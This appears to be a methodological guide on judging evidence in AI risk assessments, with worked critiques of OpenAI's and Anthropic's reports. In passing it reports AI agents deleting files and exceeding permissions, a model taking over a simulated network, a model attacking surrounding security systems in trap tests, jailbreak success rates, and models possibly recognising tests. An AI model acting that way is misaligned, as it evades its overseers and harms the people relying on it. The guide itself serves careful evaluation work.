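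In spring 2026, AISI recorded the model taking over a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts (95% interval: 31% to 83%). The model may have succeeded only because nobody was defending the network, or because it exploited a fault in the simulation. If it repeatedly failed on a defended network, the result would support a claim only about undefended networks, and if logs showed that it had exploited a fault, the result would not support even that claim. Applying the result to real companies requires more evidence.

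For an incident trend, the crash data that Mengesha and colleagues collected give:

Between 2024 and 2025, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the US fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Because the mileage is uncertain, the drop could be anywhere from a fifth to just over a half. It could be due to better software, faster growth at the company with the safest cars, or less complete reporting of minor crashes. If separate figures for each company showed that no company's rate had fallen, better software would not explain the drop. Applying these findings to cars with a human driver would require more evidence.

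The sentence stating which results would change the conclusion is the hardest to write, and it is best to write it before new data arrive. An analyst who can't think of any such result should ask whether the conclusion depends on the evidence at all.

### Choosing the verb

Readers tend to remember the verb in a claim and forget the caveats. These invented sentences about AI agents that delete files show what a writer claims by using each verb and what a reader may wrongly infer.

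| Verb | Example | What a reader may wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Can | "In a test, the agent deleted files without permission, so it can do this." | It often does |
| Did | "In May the agent deleted a customer's files." | Other agents behave the same way |
| Is associated with | "Companies that run more agents lose more files." | The agents deleted them |
| Predicts | "Agents that failed our test lost more files in the next quarter." | Training an agent to pass the test would save files |
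| Causes | "Teams that we randomly assigned an agent lost more files." | Every team would lose more |

"Predicts" is especially likely to mislead, because statisticians also use it for a pattern within data they already have. A writer who means that should use "is associated with". "Drives", "fuels" and "leads to" are causal verbs, even though they sound less formal than "causes". "May" is ambiguous, since "the model may help attackers" can mean that it sometimes does or that nobody knows whether it does.

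### Probability and confidence

A risk assessment should state the probability of harm and the confidence in the evidence separately. Suppose one agent exceeds its permissions in 50 of 1,000 representative runs, and another does so in 1 of 20. The best estimate is 5% for both, but the 95% interval is about 4% to 7% for the first agent and 1% to 24% for the second, so a few more runs could change the second estimate a lot. Confidence also depends on factors the intervals don't account for, such as whether the agents recognised that they were being tested.

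The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has separate scales for confidence and probability. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high, then uses both ratings to assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. It expresses probability in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%, "likely" for at least 66%, "unlikely" for at most 33% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. The confidence levels are similar in purpose to GRADE's ratings in medicine. AI assessors could copy the scheme, for example by writing "unlikely (low confidence, because all the tests came from one developer)".

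If an assessment doesn't rate risk and uncertainty on separate scales, a reader may not be able to tell which has changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. More uncertainty can raise a probability. If an assessor was sure that a risk was 1% and now thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average rises to 3%. But a reader who sees only "low" can't distinguish this from new evidence that the risk is definitely 3%. The two call for different responses, because in the first case further tests could bring the figure back down to 1%.

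### When a search finds nothing

"We found no evidence of harm" can follow a thorough search, a brief one or none at all. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Let p be the probability of a problem before the search, and d the chance that the search would find the problem if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the new probability is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

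| Chance of finding a real problem (d) | Probability before (p) | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4% |

Only the last row justifies a claim close to "evidence of absence". An assessor should therefore describe the search and give at least a rough estimate of d. For repeated tests, the 3/n bound serves the same purpose.

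On most safety benchmarks, d is close to zero for problems that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and judged that only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 specified which risks they didn't cover, although such a list would help stop readers from assuming that a good score means a system is safe.

Incident data can mislead in a similar way. When MIT's tracker rates an incident's severity for a type of harm, "Negligible" includes cases where no harm of that type was reported. If a news story about a data leak doesn't mention anyone's distress, the leak can count as negligible for psychological harm. An analyst who averages these ratings treats a lack of reporting as evidence that people were unharmed.

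An assessor should sometimes give no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues give none when a range spans more than a factor of 100. An assessor should also decline when plausible denominators reverse the direction of a trend, as happened with deepfake scams, or when the answer depends almost entirely on one untested assumption. The assessor should then say what is missing and who could supply it, since a decision may have to go ahead anyway. For example, "We can't estimate attacks per attempt, because banks don't publish failed attempts" is more useful than "unknown".

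### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described Astra's hacking ability in three different ways within a month. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra meets the threshold.

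"Cannot rule out" describes the tests as much as the model, because a developer could say it about any model that nobody has tested properly. The phrase is more informative if the developer also says what result would have ruled the capability out, which OpenAI didn't do in its August announcement. It can still be reason enough to act when the stakes are high, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls.

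More evidence supports the September conclusion. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra used two zero-days during that test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

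These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected systems. The claim that it can do so in "many" systems is an inference. OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, say how many attempts failed, or explain how much the experts helped. It has a good reason to withhold some of this, since details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. If OpenAI is overstating Astra's abilities, the main result would be unnecessary safeguards, so readers don't need full proof.

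They should demand more for OpenAI's other conclusion, that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

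The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so this figure isn't the chance of a successful attack. It does mean the case for release depends heavily on those other safeguards, and the announcement gives no comparable figures for them.

OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra "made no such attempts in these tests". That wording is exemplary, and OpenAI adds that the figures don't describe normal use. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate of attempts. It's also unclear why Sol's figure differs from the 48% OpenAI reported for a similar test, described earlier. The trap results don't justify calling Astra "our most aligned model to date", since Astra may have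 recognised the traps.

### Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. Treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities commits Anthropic to suitable safeguards, but Anthropic is not claiming that anyone has proved the model could help make a weapon.

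The CB-2 finding relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also judged to be below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic infers that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

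The argument from weaknesses is the stronger of the two, because a model that lacks one necessary skill will fail however good it is at everything else. Overall similarity is riskier evidence, especially if a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose a threshold is 100 on some scale, and the developer carefully tests a model that scores 80. If each later model scores 6 points more than the one before, the fourth of these will score 104, even though every comparison found a modest difference. The definition of a threshold can also change. Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in August, so readers comparing findings from different months have to check which version applied.

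The system card's summary doesn't name the weaknesses or give the number of experts who identified them, which matters because a judgement by three specialists deserves less confidence than the same judgement by thirty. The summary cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research, but mentions none for the chemical and biological findings. It also states that Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Both statements depend on how hard the testers searched.

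### What the incident databases warn about

MIT and the OECD both publish caveats that an analyst should include in any claim based on their data. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary, that the quality of reports varies, and that its language model sometimes misclassifies incidents. It advises readers to treat trends as "indicative" and check them with further analysis. The warning about "some degree of sampling bias" doesn't specify the bias's size or direction, so an analyst has to estimate both, for example by working through the six filters described earlier.

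The OECD states that its monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents and that it doesn't independently verify the news reports. Including an incident doesn't mean that the OECD endorses the account. "The OECD's software classified 400 news events as incidents" is therefore more accurate than "the OECD recorded 400 incidents", which implies too much authority.

The monitor also changed its method in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is relabelling earlier events with the new method, but until it finishes, a jump in the data around that date could come from the change in method. A reader can look up the news articles behind a particular incident, but can't easily find the events that the software wrongly rejected.

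### Do developers explain their conclusions?

A developer can publish pages of scores without explaining why they show that a model is safe enough to release. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, and that Anthropic's judgement now rests on "vibes". But thezvi accepts one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 5 doesn't cross thresholds that the similarly capable Mythos model didn't cross.

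Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring the developer of an AI system to state which claims its tests support, and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone uses the system in a critical field such as healthcare.

Anthropic's longer risk reports partly answer the criticism. The February *Risk Report* (2026) organised its argument about sabotage under numbered claims, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) does the same for misalignment more broadly. One claim in the August report is that severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the models' actual training, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

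Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each argument would produce that figure from a starting point of 50%. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying the odds gives:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36, or a probability of about 3%

If all four arguments depended on the same mistaken assumption, the probability would be much closer to 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the arguments. Setting out the claims separately lets a critic make this objection precisely.

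The limitations are also specific. One is that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says only that its alignment testing "still has limits", which is true of all testing and gives readers nothing to check.

### What STREAM and the EU Code ask for

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because developers' reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of their tests. Its first version has 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations, grouped into six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, how testers brought out the model's ability, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the results were interpreted. Developers can use it as a checklist, and reviewers to assess a published report.

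*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before STREAM, so gaps in them aren't evidence that developers ignored it. STREAM covers benchmark evaluations and excludes randomised trials with people. A complete report can still describe a bad test, but readers will be able to see what is wrong with it.

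The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals more with the argument for release. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. For each of these models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including the safety margins. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is similar to the template's sentence about what would change the conclusion. The public may see only a summary, so outside reviewers still depend largely on what developers choose to publish.

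*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out four levels of openness: disclosure, sharing the data and code, independent verification of both, and testing whether the result holds when other people repeat the work. It argues that researchers should make stronger claims only as they reach higher levels. It cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. Reviewers should therefore be more cautious about an exact figure than about its direction, even when the data are public.

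### Faults to look for

A reviewer with little time can start with these:

- The verb is stronger than the evidence, as when a survey becomes proof that AI "drives" depression.
- A count has no denominator, or the denominator covers different systems from the count.
- A percentage comes without the number of runs or cases behind it.
- "No evidence" appears without a description of the search.
- One word, such as "low", covers both the probability of harm and confidence in the evidence.
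- A new model inherits an old model's safety finding because the two seem similar.
- The definition of a threshold or the method of counting changed between two dates that the author compares.
- The caveats would fit any study and don't say which way the result might be wrong.
- The author never says what result would change the conclusion.
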